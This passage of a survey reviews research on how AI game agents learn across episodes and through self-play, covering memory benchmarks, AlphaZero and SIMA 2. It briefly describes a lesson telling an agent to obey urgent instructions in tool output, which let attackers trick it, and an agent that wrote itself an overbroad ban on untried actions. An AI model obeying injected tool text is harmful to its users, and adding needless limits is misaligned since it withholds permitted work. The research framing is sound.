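Δ(u) = (1/|C|) Σ [J(Θ ⊕ u, x) − J(Θ, x)], summed over every case x in C

where Θ is the original agent, Θ ⊕ u is the same agent with the lesson in memory, and J is the average score from an automatic check, between 0 and 1. If the agent solves four of ten near-transfer cases without the lesson and eight with it, Δ is +0.4. If it solves seven of ten boundary cases without the lesson and four with it, Δ is −0.3, and the team would record a boundary harm of 0.3. A developer who tested only levels with working yellow tiles would see a large improvement and miss the harm.

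The study found that many lessons helped on near-transfer cases but hurt on boundary cases. Broad lessons with no stated conditions did more damage than specific ones, both on boundary cases and on tasks the agent had already solved. Errors accumulated as the agent added lessons, especially if it kept every lesson that improved the episode it came from. Replaying the same level with a new note is therefore a poor test of the note.

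In one run of the main experiments, the agent proposed 380 lessons. The team's tests rejected 101 that had improved similar tasks by enough to look useful. These lessons failed 22.82% of the cases meant to expose overreach and lowered scores on previously solved cases by an average of 4.85 percentage points. For the 104 lessons that passed, the figures were 1.28% and 0.60 points. Part of this difference is expected because the team selected lessons on these same measures. The count of 101 is better evidence of how common the problem is. More than a quarter of the proposed lessons would have entered memory under a rule that required only that they help on similar tasks.

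Large memories can also harm performance. When Tang and colleagues let an agent keep every lesson, its success rate first rose, then levelled off and eventually fell, while searching the memory took more computation. A growing library of notes or skills shows only that the agent keeps adding to it, so developers who report the library's size still have to show that the agent plays better with it.

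### Testing a lesson before keeping it

The remedy that Tang and colleagues propose is falsification-gated self-evolution, which treats each lesson as a hypothesis. The agent has to state when the lesson applies, what it should do differently, what effect to expect, and which automatic check can confirm that effect. The system then adds the lesson temporarily and runs three sets of tests:

- On 8 cases where the lesson should help, it must raise the average score by at least 3 percentage points.
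- On 16 cases chosen to make it fail, the failure rate must be at most 5%. One failure in 16 is already 6.25%, so the lesson must pass all of them.
- On 16 cases that the agent could already solve, the average loss must be at most 1 percentage point.

The system saves a lesson to permanent memory if it passes the test. If a lesson helps but fails in cases that a narrower condition could exclude, the system rewrites the condition once and tests the lesson again. It rejects all other lessons. It also monitors the lessons it keeps and stops retrieving any that fail too often.

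One lesson in the experiments told the agent to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". This raised scores on similar tasks by 10.4 points, but the lesson failed 3 of 16 difficult cases because the agent also applied it to other requests, such as those for a second event. The system then limited the lesson to requests that explicitly ask for a new time when exactly one event matches, which reduced the gain to 7.6 points and the failures to zero. Another lesson told the agent to follow urgent instructions that appeared in a tool's output. It helped with some tasks but failed 5 of 16 difficult cases, including attempts to trick the agent. The system rejected this lesson because no narrower condition separated the good cases from the bad.

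The team removed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. With the full method, 3.6% of the lessons that entered memory later proved harmful.

| Version | Harmful lessons among those kept | Success on WebArena, a set of website tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.6% | 39.8% |
| No cases chosen to make the lesson fail | 10.6% | 37.4% |
| A language model's judgement in place of automatic checks | 9.4% | 36.7% |
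| Free-form lessons with no stated conditions | 11.3% | 35.6% |

Dropping the difficult cases nearly tripled the share of harmful lessons but lowered WebArena success by only 2.4 points, so an overall score can stay fairly steady while an agent's memory accumulates bad advice. The third row is relevant to Continual Harness, whose Refiner is a language model that judges the evidence for its own rules. Karten's team acknowledges that misleading evidence can corrupt the agent's picture of a game. Confidence ratings may help, but a model that misreads the record can also rate its mistake highly.

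The tests in the full method are useful but not conclusive. A lesson that fails in 10% of relevant cases will still pass all 16 of 16 independent tests nearly one time in five. The tests also require an automatic check and a supply of suitable cases. Many games have a reliable check, since a level is either complete or not. However, trying 40 cases with and without a lesson can take 80 attempts. That is practical in a simulator with saved positions, but it would ruin the result in ARC-AGI-3, where every action counts against the score.

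An agent can use fewer actions by testing a rule against play that has already happened. According to ARC Prize's description, the ARC-AGI-3 entry Retrodict logs every frame and requires a proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the agent acts on it. If the log contains one yellow tile that failed to open a door, the agent can reject the rule "yellow tiles open doors" without taking another action. A rule can pass this test and still fail on the next level, because the log cannot rule out exceptions that the agent has yet to meet.

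Other researchers apply similar checks to the whole harness. In *Harness Continual Learning* (2026), a proposed new version stays separate from the working one until an evaluator has judged whether it improves current performance, preserves earlier abilities and remains valid. This protects against edits that are bad when they are adopted, but a note can also be right when the agent saves it and wrong after the game changes. To handle that case, the system in *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) revises the notes, or reflections, that the agent retrieved for each task in light of what happened. The paper reports better results than systems that only store reflections, on three benchmarks and with three language models, and finds that the revisions corrected overgeneralised and outdated notes. The method needs no extra test cases, but the agent has to act on a bad note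 before it can correct it, and in some games that one action loses the game.

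## Measuring what an agent carries from one episode to the next

An agent that keeps notes on Pokémon Red may play its fifth game better than its first because the notes record something it learned by playing. Or the notes may just help the model recall a walkthrough from its training data. The scores would look the same either way, so a test of cross-episode learning must first account for what the model already knew.

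### Prior knowledge of a game

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared what leading models know about official and fan-made Pokémon games. The models answered questions about Pokémon Red almost perfectly, but got fewer than 30% right on how to progress through two little-documented fan-made games. An agent with memory and layered planning then failed to obtain its first Pokémon in either of those two games. Missing knowledge may not be the only reason, because these games also have new regions and mechanics. Still, a developer who reports progress in Pokémon Red is using a game that the model could largely describe before playing it.

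Prior knowledge of a game does not always raise a model's score. In *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of adventure games, GPT-4o showed contamination and made-up details on 3 of 10 questions about specific situations. In one case it knew what the game contained but still failed to carry out the action. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no sign of prior exposure and played better. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tested whether models could put shuffled frames from the first level of Super Mario Bros in order. A few did moderately well, but performance on this task did not predict how the models ranked at playing. It therefore makes sense to measure contamination for each game rather than dismiss every result on a familiar one.

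Disguising a familiar game is easy but gives weak protection against prior knowledge. One experiment in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) replaced the X and O of tic-tac-toe with B and W and left out the game's name. Scores hardly changed, which suggests that the models were not just matching memorised boards. In their written reasoning, however, the models often recognised the game from its rules, so they could still use whatever they remembered about it.

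Rules that contradict a model's expectations protect better. *ExplorationBench* (2026) includes an invented programming language with a faulty manual. The language silently alters numbers, so a program that should print 100 prints 127. Ten AI systems wrote test programs, read the outputs, and then solved new tasks without running anything. No run scored above 15.7% before exploring, and the best reached 89.0% after four rounds. With the same number of turns but no outputs to read, the systems scored between 0.5% and 11.0%, so most of the gain came from the feedback. Results also varied greatly between runs, with the model Kimi K3 finishing one at 79.0% and another at 5.7%. All of this took place inside one context window, so it counts as learning within an episode.

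### How Learn2Play Bench measures learning

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, October 2026) extended the idea to repeated episodes. It consists of 20 new text games with hidden rules, some of which go against common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work does not. The agent receives a goal and a list of valid actions, chooses an action, and reads what happens. The game computes a score at the end of each episode. The model's weights stay fixed throughout.

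Ten of the games repeat the same instance in every episode, so an agent can improve by memorising a map or a recipe. The other ten change the instance but keep the underlying rule. In Poisoner, for example, the agent chooses dishes for a king whose tastes stay the same while the menu changes. An agent that has worked out what the king likes can use that knowledge on the next menu, where remembering only that "the first dish worked" will fail. Five difficult games run for ten episodes and the other fifteen for five. The team ran three trials of every game and carried no memory between them.

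To compare games with different scales, Li and colleagues divide each score by a reference score for that game and multiply by 100. Let yₜ be the average of these normalised scores at episode t, over the three trials, and let T be the number of episodes. Learning Gain compares the end of a series with its beginning:

LG = (average of the last k scores) − (average of the first k scores), with k = min(3, ⌊T/2⌋)

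Learning Slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits all the scores:

LS = Σ (t − t̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / Σ (t − t̄)²

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages of the episode numbers and the scores. Suppose an agent scores 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. With five episodes, k is 2, so the gain is (50 + 60)/2 − (20 + 30)/2 = 55 − 25 = 30. For the slope, the episode numbers differ from their average by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the scores differ from theirs by −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20. The products add up to 100 and the squared episode differences add up to 10, so the slope is 10 points per episode.

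Neither measure directly reflects how quickly an agent learns. An agent that works out the game after one episode and scores 20, 60, 60, 60 and 60 has a gain of only 20 and a slope of 8, although it learned sooner and averaged 52 points instead of 40. The gain also depends on the number of episodes. A steady rise of 5 points per episode gives a gain of 15 over five episodes and 35 over ten. Readers should look at the average score, and preferably the whole curve, alongside the gain.

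### The same agent with and without memory

The most informative comparison in the benchmark is between two versions of the agent that differ only in memory. One discards its history after each episode. The other puts the full record of earlier episodes into its prompt, dropping the oldest only if they no longer fit.

| Model | Gain without memory | Gain with full histories | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
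| Kimi K3 | +0.3 | +16.9 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −5.1 | +11.4 | 16.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | −0.1 | +5.9 | 6.0 |

For Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, the standard deviations between trials range from 2.8 to 4.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain differences of more than 16. The result for GPT-5 Mini is less certain. An agent that forgets everything should have a gain near zero, so the −5.1 for Opus 5 without memory is a little surprising. It may be due to chance, or the later instances of the changing games may be harder. Both versions play the same instances, so the difference of 16.5 between them is a better estimate of what Opus 5 gained from its memory than the +11.4 alone.

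This comparison also helps separate prior knowledge from what the agent learns across episodes. A model that learned how to win during training can do so in the first episode and without any memory, which raises both versions' scores equally. Prior knowledge could still produce a difference if the history helped the model recognise a game from its training data. New games with unusual rules make that much less likely.

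The version without memory also shows why developers should not report only an agent's best score. Kimi K3 averaged 31.9 points without memory, but its best episode in each trial averaged 54.7. Taking the best of several attempts added almost 23 points without any learning across episodes.

Li and colleagues also tested four methods that turn experience into lessons, workflows or revised prompts. With Kimi K3, none matched the gain from full histories, and Reflexion came closest at +14.8. With Opus 5, Reflexion (+11.6) and ReasoningBank (+12.3), which stores short reasoning lessons, did about as well as full histories, so the advantage of raw records depends on the model. Summaries can also mislead an agent. In one run of GemForge, where players combine ingredients into gems, an Opus 5 agent tried a single advanced combination and failed. Its prompt for the fifth episode included an instruction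 never to attempt any other advanced combination, although at least one would have worked. Tang and colleagues found the same kind of overbroad lesson in other software. Li and colleagues caution that the GemForge case does not establish why the methods' overall results differ.

### Scores and learning can come apart

Li and colleagues compared eleven models using OpenCode, an open-source coding harness that gives the model a command line and files. They also tested some models in other harnesses and recruited college students to play the same games. The table shows some of the results. "Best score" is the average of the highest scores in each trial.

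| Player | Gain | Slope | Best score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | +23.0 | 5.22 | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | +23.8 | 5.88 | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | +21.3 | 5.13 | 74.5 | 53.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | +25.2 | 6.30 | 72.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini, OpenCode | +9.2 | 1.83 | 34.0 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no memory | −0.1 | 0.36 | 48.7 | 30.5 |
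| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | +27.1 | 6.59 | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Best human in each game | +21.6 | 7.33 | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Average of all human players | +10.4 | 2.72 | 43.6 | 31.2 |

Among the models in OpenCode, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest scores, but Qwen 3.8 Max improved the most from episode to episode. But their gains are only 2.2 points apart, with standard deviations of about 4, so another set of trials could reverse the order. Opus 5.5 also had less room to improve because it scored higher on average. GPT-5 Mini is clearer evidence that a higher score doesn't imply more improvement across episodes. It scored far better in a simple harness that erased its memory than in OpenCode, yet it improved only in OpenCode.

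The harness mattered about as much as the model. Claude Opus 5 gained 21.3 points in OpenCode and 27.1 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, where it led all the agents on all four measures. A learning result therefore applies to the model and harness together and may not hold for the same model in a different harness.

The comparison with people needs care because the "best human" row reports the top scorer among 21 to 30 participants in each game, while the agents' figures average three trials with no such selection. On average, participants' best scores were lower than those of every OpenCode model except GPT-5 Mini. Participants also played without code, which some agents used to work out hidden rules. The records suggest that people and agents approached the games differently. When their score had just dropped, the top three players in each game went on to beat their own record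 in the following episode in 33% of cases, while the Opus 5 agents in the comparison did so in 22%. People also varied their actions more between episodes.

A separate experiment tested whether agents learned the rule or just the instance. Agents played ten episodes of the same instance, and ten in which the instance changed but the rule did not. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose the fastest of the nine agents when the instance repeated, by 4.90 points per episode, but by only 2.23 when it changed. Claude Opus 5's rate fell from 4.10 to 3.51. Rates on the changing games often vary by a point or more between trials, so a drop as small as Opus 5's may be noise, but Sonnet 5's is hard to explain that way. In one office game, Opus 5 had learned to tell from the objects on a boss's desk which actions that boss would like, and it scored 137 with new bosses. Sonnet 5 tested each boss from scratch and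 scored 67 with the same number of actions. These results are good evidence of transfer between instances of a game, but the experiment did not test transfer to a different game.

### What the agent learned, and from where

A rising score alone doesn't show what an agent found out. *AstronautBench* (Yu and Tian, November 2026) is a benchmark that examines this more directly using Outer Wilds, a 2019 game about exploring a small solar system. About 22 minutes after the player wakes up, the sun explodes and the player wakes again at the same campfire, with every physical change undone. The game has no levels or items to collect, so only knowledge carries over. For example, an electrical layer blocks the core of one planet until the player learns that a jellyfish can carry them through it.

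In the agent, a language model plans each action from the images it sees. A small trained network or the model's own gamepad inputs then carry the action out. The agent writes what it learns into a knowledge base that survives each loop, and every record includes the frames that support it. After each of eight loops, Yu and Tian took three measurements:

- **Progress** is the number of named places the agent has entered and the number of "rumor facts", short entries in the ship's log, that it has revealed.
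- **Knowledge** is the share of 164 questions about the game world that it answers correctly from memory.
- **Grounding** is whether a correct answer comes with evidence from the agent's own play. The agent has to cite the loop, the frames and its position at the time, and two language models judge whether the frames support the answer.

Yu and Tian measured grounding because an agent can answer correctly without having seen the evidence. They cite *Answering Without Arriving* (Garg, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent had to walk to a target in simulated houses and then answer multiple-choice questions about a route to it. The agent moved about a metre on average and never reached the target in 200 episodes, yet it answered 45.5% of the questions correctly. The same model scored 45.4% with no images, and random guessing would score about 33%. When Garg and colleagues gave the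 model images from the correct route, it scored 57.4%, so the route contained useful evidence that the agent had not collected.

In AstronautBench, the three measures gave different impressions of the same run. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the planner, correct answers rose from 14.6% of all questions after the first loop to 26.8% after the eighth. The ranges in the table are the two judges' figures.

| GPT-6.1 Sol with its knowledge base | After loop 3 | After loop 8 |
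|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20.7–21.3% | 26.8% |
| Correct answers with supporting evidence | 12.8–15.2% | 15.9–18.3% |
| Places entered | 44 | 57 |
| Rumor facts revealed | 9 | 9 |
| Records in the knowledge base | 618 | 1,046 |

The agent's number of correct answers nearly doubled over the eight loops, but it discovered no new rumor facts after the third. The judges accepted the evidence for only 26 or 30 of its 44 correct answers at the end (59% or 68%). That share had been at least 75% after the first loop, so the agent's supported knowledge grew more slowly than its number of correct answers.

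Between loops 4 and 8, 21 answers became correct, and 12 of them cited only evidence from earlier loops. The agent may have made better use of old records, or it may have become more willing to answer, since it attempted 39 questions after loop 3 and 48 after loop 8. The number of correct answers rose by only ten because at least eleven other answers stopped being correct. Small changes from one loop to the next are therefore weak evidence of learning.

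Yu and Tian combine knowledge and grounding in one score, which adds a point for a correct answer with evidence and subtracts one for a correct answer without it. A wrong answer leaves the score unchanged. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, the score fell from 7.3 to 4.9 between the first and last loops, even though the agent gave 20 more correct answers and had evidence for 8 of them. Separate figures for knowledge and grounding are easier to interpret than the combined score.

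The study has one run for each of its three conditions, so its results describe only those runs. A Gemini 4 Argon agent got only about 8% of the questions right by the end. GPT-6.1 Sol without the knowledge base entered 47 places and revealed 6 facts, fewer than with it. This run was not a true no-memory control, because the agent could still look up frames from earlier loops. It also did not know about the questions, which may have changed how it explored.

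The judges are another weakness. They are the same two models as the planners, and nobody compared their decisions with people's. They agreed on whether a correct answer had enough support 92.4% of the time for the GPT-6.1 Sol run but only 61.8% for the Gemini run. They may also reject good evidence because a frame shows an object without naming it. Finally, Yu and Tian wrote their questions from the public Outer Wilds wiki, so a model could remember a fact from pretraining and then find frames that fit it. The grounding check therefore reduces the problem of prior knowledge but doesn't remove it.

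### Practising in one setting and testing in another

*S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) separates practice from testing. Its seven text games include Minesweeper, Snake and a version of Plants vs. Zombies. The practice settings are usually more forgiving. In Snake, hitting a wall has no effect during practice but ends the game during a test, and Minesweeper gives two extra lives in practice. The tests use different random seeds, so an agent cannot do well just by memorising the boards it practised on. Nothing that happens in a test enters the agent's memory or training data.

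During practice, the agent does not see its true score and has to judge its own moves. It can use the experience by keeping the full history in its prompt, writing a summary, or training its weights. With the first two methods, the agent practises for 30 episodes and is tested on three episodes at the start and after every third practice episode.

Neither histories nor summaries were better overall. Across 49 pairings of a model with a game, summaries produced more improvement in 25, histories in 21, and three were ties. GPT-5.5 averaged 44.0 points in Plants vs. Zombies with histories and 33.5 with summaries, but in Minesweeper it did better with summaries, scoring 0.742 compared with 0.604 with histories. Shi and colleagues suggest that summaries work when a short rule covers the game and fail when success depends on details of the current position.

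Training gave even less consistent results. The team trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on its own practice games and tested it without any history or summary. In Trust Evolution, a game about cooperating with or cheating an opponent, its score rose from 0 to a peak of 30. In Plants vs. Zombies, its score fell from 23 to 6 after the first update and stayed there. Its scores in three other games stayed at zero. The fall in Plants vs. Zombies may have happened because the forgiving practice games taught habits that fail under strict rules, but the team did not test this.

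Models that judged their own moves more accurately did not improve more either. Across 98 runs, the correlation between judgement accuracy and the change in score at the next test was −0.01.

On S³Gym's main measure of improvement, lucky scores can register as learning. The measure adds up the area where test scores are above the first score and ignores any time spent below it. Suppose an agent scores 10, 14, 10, 6 and 10 on tests three practice episodes apart. Its average equals its starting score, but the measure records an improvement of 12, the area of the one rise above 10. An unlucky first test would inflate the result even more. Each test has only three episodes, and there is no control agent that practises without keeping anything, so the smaller gains in S³Gym are hard to distinguish from noise.

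### Why none of these benchmarks tests recursion

There is good evidence that agents can learn across episodes with fixed weights. It comes mainly from Learn2Play Bench, which compared agents with and without memory. The agents improved only when they kept something from earlier episodes, and some applied a rule to instances they had not seen. Recursive self-improvement would also require the agent to get better at producing such improvements, but the benchmarks measure only how well it plays or what it knows.

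In Learn2Play Bench, people chose how each agent stores experience, and every trial starts with an empty memory. An agent might discover in one game that it learns faster by changing one thing at a time. It could use this insight in later episodes of the same game but not in the next game, and neither Learning Gain nor Learning Slope would distinguish the insight from the discovery of one more rule.

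AstronautBench has a similar limitation. The agent adds records to its knowledge base, but the procedure for writing them and the trained controller stay the same. No new rumor facts appeared after loop 3, but this isn't evidence against recursion either, since poor control or a lack of time could have caused it.

S³Gym's training experiment comes closest to recursive self-improvement, because the same weights play the game and judge the practice. Training could change the improver by making the model a better or worse judge of later practice, but the tests measure only how well the trained model plays. To find out whether training also changed the model's ability to improve an agent, researchers would need an improver comparison, in which the original and trained models each produce training data for the same starting agent.

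New games like those in Learn2Play Bench would also suit an improver comparison for agents that keep notes, because the agents could gain experience on some games and be tested on the others.

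## Changing the weights through self-play and recorded play

Notes help an agent only if the harness loads them and the model reads them correctly. Training stores what the agent learned in its weights, so the agent plays differently even with an empty context and no memory. Training is the usual way to change weights, but *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes a preprint reporting that a language model edited some of its own weights directly. The training data can be recordings of people playing, recordings of the agent playing, or games from self-play, in which a program plays both sides.

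### How AlphaZero learns

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the clearest example of self-play. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a board position and puts out a probability p for each move and a number v, its estimate of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Training starts from random weights and repeats three steps:

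1. **Search.** Before each move, the program explores possible continuations in 800 simulations. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that led to good positions in earlier simulations, or that it has rarely tried. The share of simulations that went to each move becomes a new set of probabilities, π.
2. **Play.** The program draws its move from π, for both sides, until the game ends. The rules then give the result z, which is +1, 0 or −1.
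3. **Fitting.** Training adjusts the weights so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z.

The third step minimises the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖W‖²

where the sum runs over all moves a, and π stands for the search's probabilities instead of the agent's policy. The last term discourages large weights.

Suppose a position has three legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and estimates the result at 0.2. The search returns probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, and the player wins. The first term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and the second is 1.09, so the loss is 1.73 before the penalty on large weights. If training changes the network's probabilities to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 and its estimate to 0.5, the loss falls to 1.02. The network now gives the highest probability to the move that previously took 800 simulations to find, and the next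 search starts from these better probabilities.

The search can be wrong, especially early in training when v is close to random. The results of finished games gradually correct v, which makes later searches more reliable.

In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games and 64 to train the network. It then played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 28 and drawing 72. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, so a large part of its strength came from its trained weights.

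This is durable weight learning, but people designed the improver, and its search method, loss and schedule of 700,000 training steps did not change during a run. The developers changed the improver between programs. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, let a new network generate training games only after it had won more than 55% of its games against the previous best. AlphaZero has no such test and always uses its latest weights.

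AlphaZero's search relies on its network, so its improver arguably gets better as the network trains. Games by a half-trained network surely teach a beginner more than random games do. The later version would therefore probably win an improver comparison on chess, but because it knows more chess. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network from random weights for each of chess, shogi and Go, so nothing AlphaZero learned in chess helped it learn shogi. To find out whether an agent has become a better learner, researchers need to run the improver comparison on a held-out game.

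### Whether a closed system can gain information

AlphaZero received no human games, yet it ended up with strategies that it did not have at the start. Some critics of self-improvement argue that a closed system cannot do this, because it has no source of new information. The argument has a precise form in information theory, the data processing inequality. Let X be an unknown fact, Y the data a program receives, and Z anything the program computes from Y without further access to X. Then

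I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No computation on Y can reveal more about X than Y already did.

The inequality is correct, and it does limit self-play. A program has to get facts about the outside world from outside. A chess program cannot learn which opening a particular opponent dislikes by playing itself, however long it plays. An agent practising on its own copy of a video game cannot learn what the publisher will change next year.

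The rules of a game like chess already determine the best move in every position, but nobody has enough computing power to work them all out. A real program therefore gains a great deal from self-play, although one with unlimited computing power would gain nothing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes this argument in general terms and uses AlphaZero as one of its examples. The paper defines epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Epiplexity can grow through computation even when the data contain no new facts about the world.

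*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies the idea to language models that generate their own training data. It separates the structure in the data that a model with a given capacity and computing budget can learn, S, from the part that remains unpredictable to it, H. Perfectly played tic-tac-toe games soon have low S and low H because a program quickly learns everything in them, while random moves have low S and high H because they contain nothing to learn. Training works best between these extremes. Self-play can therefore stall while the game still has undiscovered strategies, and a larger network may keep learning from games that no longer help a smaller one.

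The rules of the game were AlphaZero's most important external input. The search used them to determine which moves were legal, what position each move would lead to, when a game was over and who had won. Silver and colleagues also used the rules to design the network's inputs and outputs. They based the amount of random exploration on the typical number of legal moves, and the maximum length of a chess or shogi game on the length of typical games. The signal from each game is only a win, draw or loss, but it is always correct.

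A loop in which a model judges its own answers has no such guarantee and can train on its own mistakes. Meta's SPICE, in which a Challenger writes problems for a Reasoner to solve, addresses this by basing the problems on web documents. VentureBeat's *Meta's SPICE framework lets AI systems teach themselves to reason* reports that SPICE's developers think closed-loop self-play "often stagnates due to hallucination drift". SPICE's loop is not closed, because the documents can supply both new facts and a check on the answers.

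### Elo ratings and cycles

Developers often measure progress in self-play with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The ratings predict the result of a game from the difference between two numbers. If player A has rating Rₐ and player B has rating R_b, A's expected score is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − Rₐ)/400))

Equal ratings predict 50%, a lead of 200 points predicts 76%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with e in place of 10, which would lower the 91% to 73%, but the standard scale uses 10.) A program estimates the ratings by finding the numbers that best fit a set of results.

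A single rating per player, such as Elo, works only if strength is roughly transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A usually beats C. Strength is not transitive in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always chooses paper beats one who always chooses rock, loses to one who always chooses scissors, and has the same Elo rating as both.

Self-play can go round such a cycle. Suppose generation 0 of an agent always plays rock and each new generation learns to beat the previous one. Generation 1 plays paper, generation 2 plays scissors, and generation 3 plays rock again. Suppose also that occasional random moves reduce each generation's score against its predecessor to 91%. A developer who tests only neighbouring generations would add 400 Elo points each time and report that generation 9 is 3,600 points stronger than generation 0, even though the two are the same player.

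Most games are less extreme. Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that the strategies in many games people play for fun form a shape like a spinning top. Height is overall skill, and width is the number of strategies at a given level that beat each other in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrow at both ends, because there are few ways to play extremely badly or nearly perfectly. An agent of middling strength can therefore switch between strategies for a long time without getting better overall. Training against a large and varied set of opponents helps, because if the set includes every kind of strategy at one level, an agent that beats all of them must be at a higher level.

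Keeping one side of the comparison fixed also helps. AlphaZero's rating curve includes games against an outside program with a published rating, and the final matches against Stockfish are further evidence that it did not just learn to beat itself. SPICE fixed each side in turn. The Reasoner's pass rate on a fixed set of problems rose from 55% to 85%, and questions from later versions of the Challenger lowered an early Reasoner's pass rate from 55% to 35%. The second result shows that the Challenger learned to write harder questions, but a claim that it became better at improving the Reasoner would need evidence that those questions taught the Reasoner more.

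### The attacks on KataGo

An agent can have a serious weakness even if it beats its earlier versions, other programs and every human champion. KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mainly by self-play, much as AlphaZero did. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues tried to find an opponent that could beat it.

"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes a program, the adversary, trained only to beat a version of KataGo whose weights were frozen. AlphaZero's search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way AlphaZero does. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could look for positions that KataGo would misjudge.

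The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early under a scoring rule common in computer Go, and some players dismissed this as a technicality. A later adversary won by capturing stones. It let KataGo form a ring around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until too late. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur player, learned the method and used it to beat top Go programs without a computer's help during the games.

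The adversary was otherwise a poor Go player. It beat KataGo but lost to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, so the three form a cycle. KataGo's Elo rating correctly described its results against ordinary opponents but could not predict its losses to the adversary.

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In 2024, an overlapping team of researchers tested this defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. The defences stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. These experiments show that millions of self-play games can leave a weakness that a dedicated opponent can find, and that fixing one version of it may leave others. They concern the Go programs of that time and do not prove that a defence is impossible.

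### Self-generated tasks in SIMA 2

Most video games do not clearly show whether each action was good or bad. In an open world, a player may want to pick berries or find a shelter, and the game may award no points for either. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) uses other models to set the tasks and judge the attempts.

SIMA 2 is an agent built on Gemini, Google's language model. It sees the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. It first learned from recordings of people playing, from text that Gemini wrote about some of these recordings, and through reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks. The self-improvement experiments came afterwards, in games not used in this training.

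In each round, a Gemini model looks at the game and proposes a task that the agent could probably do. The agent attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success. Training on the scored attempts then changes the agent's weights. The task-setting model can use the scores to assign more practice in skills that scored poorly. People wrote the scoring instructions and adjusted them until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos.

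The team tested the process in ASKA, a Viking survival game. They first kept the tasks fixed so that a change in the choice of tasks could not be mistaken for better play. The original agent succeeded on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After successive rounds, it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people with at least several hours' experience of the game. The team do not state how many rounds they ran.

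These scores came from the same kind of Gemini model that supplied the training reward. If that model overrates a certain way of approaching a campfire, training will teach the agent to approach campfires that way, and both the reward and the reported score will rise. The team could have checked the scores independently, because elsewhere in the paper it measured success in ASKA by automatically checking on-screen text.

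Two other results are less open to this objection. In the first, people gave the agent instructions for advancing through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of things a player can build. The trained agent got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour. People can check whether a shelter exists without relying on a model's evaluation, but the team reported this as a demonstration, not a success rate over many attempts.

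The second experiment used Genie 3, a model that generates interactive 3D worlds. The agent practised in urban scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and the team tested it in natural scenes. Scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. Gemini still did the scoring, but habits that only worked in urban scenes would not explain the gains in natural ones. The tasks were mainly about navigation, so this is evidence of transfer to new scenery more than to new kinds of problem.

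The experiments lack a control that would show how much the task-setting model contributes, such as a second agent trained for the same number of attempts on randomly chosen tasks. SIMA 2's initial training on games had lowered its scores, relative to the original Gemini model, by 19.5% on a set of difficult science questions and by 15.4% on competition mathematics. The team call these losses minor, but they report no such figures for the self-improvement rounds, so readers can't tell what the agent forgot during them. Changing the weights can damage unrelated abilities, and is harder to undo selectively than deleting a bad note.

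The SIMA 2 team calls this process "open-ended self-improvement". It produces lasting gains in play with little human work per task. However, the models that set and score the tasks do not learn from the results, and the training procedure stays the same. The choice of tasks adapts to the agent, but under instructions that people wrote. SIMA 2's weights therefore improve while the improver stays fixed, as in AlphaZero.

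### Gains outside the game in SPIRAL

Good's argument depends on the skill being improved also helping to make improvements, and general reasoning is more likely to do so than skill at chess. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models that play simple games against themselves also get better at mathematics and other reasoning problems.

The models played tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a small version of poker), and a trading game. All three are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Each model played both sides with the same weights, writing out its reasoning before every move and using no search. After each game, training made the winner's reasoning and moves more likely and the loser's less likely.

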